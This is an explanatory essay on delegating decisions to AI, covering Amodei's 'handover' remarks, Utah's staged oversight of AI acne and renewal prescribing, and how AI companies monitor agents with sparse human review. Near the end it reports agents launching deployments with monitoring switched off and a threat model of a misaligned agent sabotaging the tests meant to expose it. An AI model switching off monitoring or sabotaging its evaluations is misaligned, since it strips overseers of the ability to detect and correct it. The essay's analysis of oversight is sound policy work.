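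The reported view combines a prediction with a recommendation, and people can accept one without the other. For example, someone who expects a handover may want laws to prevent it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea is extremely common in AI safety circles but "people don't always think it's good", according to NDTV Profit.

Rival executives had already objected to the recommendation. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman had called losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Both sound as if they support a fixed list, but neither named a decision that people should keep, so nobody can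 check their companies' products against what they said.

Amodei answered on the day of the Axios report in a post that NDTV Profit published in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and distinguished AI governing society, which he rejects outright, from AI doing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but he would consider limits where AI builds its own successors or where people lose their jobs too fast to adapt. He also wants caution where AI does safety research that people may not be able to trust, and he expects people to keep some activities because they enjoy them.

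He accused some AI chiefs of repeating slogans like "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products as Anthropic. The way the companies work gives this some support. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

Some of his earlier remarks are harder to reconcile with the post, which doesn't mention them. The Straits Times recalls a February 2026 interview with *The New York Times* in which he said of decisions where lives or safety are at stake that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as emergency braking. But the distinction doesn't account for how much is at stake. It counts a life-or-death medical decision as a task, while many people who want a fixed list would put that decision near the top. In late 2024 he had also predicted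 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order people around, which is much closer to government, though he was making a prediction, not a proposal.

Fully autonomous weapons show most clearly the difference between a fixed list of human decisions and a shrinking one. Amodei had said that they might one day be needed to defend democracy, yet he says he risked Anthropic's future by refusing to let its current models be used for them. Better technology or a more dangerous enemy could end that ban. The Red Cross, however, wants a treaty banning weapons that directly target people, and would keep that ban even if the weapons became very accurate.

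### When does a task become government?

Amodei argues that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He is answering an old defence of autocracy, that one ruler decides better and faster than a quarrelling democracy. He doubts this claim, but says his argument would hold even if it were true. Because the argument doesn't depend on the ruler being human, he concludes that it applies "word for word" to government by AI.

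The argument is strong against an AI system that nobody can remove, because the people under it would be in the same position as an autocrat's subjects. It is weaker against software that an elected parliament appoints and can dismiss. Many countries already let an unelected central bank set interest rates. Voters who dislike the results can elect a parliament that changes the bank's mandate, and few people consider such a bank an autocrat. On this reading, people can delegate many decisions and still govern themselves, provided they can take those decisions back.

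A defender of Amodei's stronger conclusion can reply that citizens govern themselves only if they also form the judgements. Suppose a parliament passes every bill that an AI system drafts, without reading any of them. The parliament has formal authority because it could vote no at any time, but the system has real authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Self-government therefore requires legislators who have the legal power to refuse a bill and understand enough to use that power.

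Separating tasks from government is also harder than Amodei suggests. Braking a car is a task, but software that controls every traffic light in a city also determines how long buses wait for private cars and which neighbourhoods get the lorry traffic. Similarly, designing a cancer drug is a task, but choosing which diseases get research money is a political decision.

A judgement about individual cases can become a decision about what the law means if it is repeated often enough. Suppose a law pays a benefit to people who cannot do "suitable work" but does not define the phrase. An examiner who decides that a former bricklayer could work in a call centre settles one claim, but software that makes the same judgement in 100,000 claims settles what the law means for everyone, though no legislator chose that meaning. None of the four limits that Amodei suggests for tasks covers this case.

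To sort such cases, it helps to ask whether the system applies a rule that people have set or sets the rule itself, and whether the people who live under the result can change it. The benefits software could stay on the task side if officials wrote down what counts as suitable work and the software referred new kinds of case to them. The officials would then decide perhaps 50 questions a year instead of 100,000 claims.

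AI that helps people govern themselves raises the same difficulty. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei, describes AI that would collect citizens' opinions, find common ground and drive consensus. Amodei says people would still make the political decisions. But a system that drives consensus has to choose which compromise to put forward, and citizens may never hear of the others. They would keep more control if it offered several compromises and showed who objected to each.

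### Utah lets software prescribe

Prescribing an acne cream is a task by any of these tests. In October 2026, Utah began letting software do it in a pilot that works like a shrinking list of human decisions.

Patients of Nolla Health, a New York company, scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, picks one of eight creams or gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no person wrote it. The app costs about $5 a month and a visit to a dermatologist usually costs $150 to $300, so some patients might otherwise go untreated.

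Doctors withdraw in stages.

| Patients | What doctors check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Weekly, after it has gone |
| From then on | At least 10% of prescriptions | Monthly, after they have gone |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out further conditions. In the first stage, two independent doctors review each case. To move past it, a company must show that the doctors and the software agree at least 95% of the time, and that the software never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18 that requires it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor. After a severe adverse event, a doctor must again review every prescription. The office says pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that it requires more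 evidence where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

In an earlier pilot, which started in January 2026, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. The head of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. The board asked the state to halt the pilot. Utah kept it but removed two drugs, one of them for irregular heartbeats, so the set of human decisions can grow as well as shrink. By contrast, Nolla met the board before launching its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

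### What evidence should loosen oversight?

Agreement with doctors is an ambiguous measure of software's quality. If each doctor departs from the usual treatment in a random 5% of cases, two doctors will agree with each other about 90% of the time, while software that always picks the usual treatment will agree with each of them 95% of the time and pass Utah's test. That software should pass, but worse software would also pass if the doctors approved whatever it proposed.

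As part of the answer, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement among doctors. If doctors accept 99% of the software's choices but match each other only 90% of the time, they are probably deferring to it. The comparison works only if the doctors choose a treatment before they see the software's choice.

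Disagreements also differ in importance, but a simple count gives the same weight to a doctor who would have chosen a milder cream and a doctor who notices that the patient is pregnant. Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk, and after about three months none of those it had reported was worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

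A clean record over a few cases is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients, there is a 90% chance that the mistake won't occur in the first 100 patients, and a 61% chance that it won't occur in the first 500. A regulator would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. Five hundred patients may well be enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but would be far too few for blood thinners.

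Competence at one decision is also weak evidence of competence at another. Doctronic's pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so easy renewals could have cleared the software to renew riskier drugs. Utah now requires 250 within each group of medicines. It also sets different standards for different drugs. Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Its software has to check for signs of mania and suicidal thoughts, which are more dangerous to miss than a symptom such as dry skin.

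The monthly sample in the last stage is better at revealing a problem than at protecting individual patients. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets five wrong. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Over six months, that chance rises to about 96%, but by then 30 patients have had the wrong cream. The delay is acceptable for a cream that patients can stop using, and they will often notice that their skin is no better.

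When outcomes appear quickly, they are better evidence of an AI's competence than its agreement with human decisions. Nolla's patients check in every week, so within months the company should know whose acne cleared. A parole board gets no such feedback about the prisoners it keeps inside, so nobody can count the mistakes that would show whether the software is ready. Handing decisions to AI as it proves competent therefore suits prescriptions much better than parole.

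Utah's critics question the state's evidence more than its principle. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that officials should have demanded data on renewals before Doctronic started, and that they were mostly taking the company's word. The company's only publication at the time, a paper by its own scientists, found that the software's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 consultations, but diagnosis is a different skill from deciding whether a renewal is still safe. Keeping doctors in charge of every renewal at the start was therefore reasonable, and after about three months the state had not yet let the software renew anything alone.

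### What AI companies have handed over

AI companies delegate to their own systems much faster than Utah does, and nobody outside the companies sets the stages of that delegation. Pistillo and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research divide AI development into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next.

Claude writes more than 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase, a figure that matches the company's stock market filing, according to The Straits Times. Claude also "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. On Anthropic's scale, an AI system that leads completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The 26% figure is therefore not enough to show that high-level decisions are passing to AI, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest. Anthropic also reports that Claude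 works fully autonomously in no part of the research it measured, and says in *When AI builds itself* that it does not yet have an AI system that can design its own successor.

People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it from two of the company's figures. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors pass between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 transcripts to a person. Both estimates count only dedicated safety checks, not engineers' reviews of their own agents' work, and the Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

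Having people review a tiny share of transcripts can be enough if the monitors pick the right ones, just as airport staff open only the bags that look suspicious on the scanner. The companies have let outsiders test the monitors by planting bad behaviour, but no one has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to require one, as US law does for airport screeners, who see images of fake weapons during ordinary shifts. Apollo has run the tests of the monitors, so it would probably gain from such a rule, but the gap it describes is real. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists the reliability of its reviewers as future work.

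Reviewers can also fall behind. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at Anthropic, reading them at the reviewers' usual pace of 50 a week would take almost two years. They would surely speed up in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

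The decisions that remain with people are whether to start an expensive training run, release a model or relax the monitoring of agents. Senior staff and safety committees make them. It is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leaving with people. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions", without saying which. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models fully autonomously, but he hasn't specified which decisions people should keep either.

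Competition puts pressure on organizations not to wait for a person. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for work that AI can do and one for a manager's approval. Skipping the approval would save a tenth of the time. If AI then does its part ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, and skipping the approval would save more than half. The pressure to do without the manager has grown, even though she is as careful as before. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

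This is a good reason for companies to publish a list of reserved decisions now, while they lose relatively little by keeping those decisions with humans. Training a new model is also a form of government as well as an engineering task, because the choices made in training shape how the system will treat everyone who later depends on it, and those people have no vote inside the company.

### Can people take the power back?

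Delegation is revocable only if people can take over again, which requires more than the legal right to do so. Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again. This would be easy now because the state's doctors still know how to treat acne and Nolla has only a few hundred patients to hand over.

Switching off the software would be harder after ten years. One of Doctronic's founders hopes that software will let each doctor manage thousands more patients. Suppose a state has 1,000 doctors looking after 1.5 million people, or 1,500 each. Software lets each doctor look after 4,500, so the state trains fewer doctors and is left with 333. If a serious fault then appears, the state can switch off the software the same day, but without it the remaining doctors can care for only 500,000 people, and new ones take about a decade to train. Officials would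 probably leave the faulty software running.

Staff can lose skills even if they keep their jobs. Anthropic has reported that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". OpenAI has warned that people could lose practical control over AI development because they no longer understand the research. An engineer in that position may be able to stop the system but could not continue the work without it.

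The cheapest protection is to have people keep deciding some cases themselves. Utah could have doctors decide the monthly 10% themselves instead of checking the software's answers. They would see its answer only after giving their own and could then change their minds, so patients would still get the better answer. The doctors would keep up their skills, and the state would get an independent measure of the software's performance. An agency could also run one office without the software for a week each year to practice working without it and learn how many staff it needs to keep.

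Keeping a reserve of people who can do the work without AI costs money, but it preserves the option of handing the work back to them. The expense is worthwhile where a failure would hurt many people at once and replacements take years to train. Sorting post by hand, for example, does not need such a reserve.

An AI system could also make itself hard to remove. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with bad aims that helps train its successors could pass those aims on, or sabotage the tests that would expose them. They report that some of OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Staff who rely on AI to tell them whether it is working properly may never learn that they have a reason to take back control. Some checks therefore have to stay with people, or with tools the system cannot alter, for as long as the delegation lasts.

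Permission for AI to make medical decisions is easier to withdraw if it expires. Utah's pilots last at most 12 months, and the office may extend each one twice. If officials do nothing, the permission lapses and doctors decide again. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services permanently. Officials would then have to act to get the power back, probably against a company with many patients and good lawyers. If licences instead expired every few years, the company would have to present fresh evidence to renew them.
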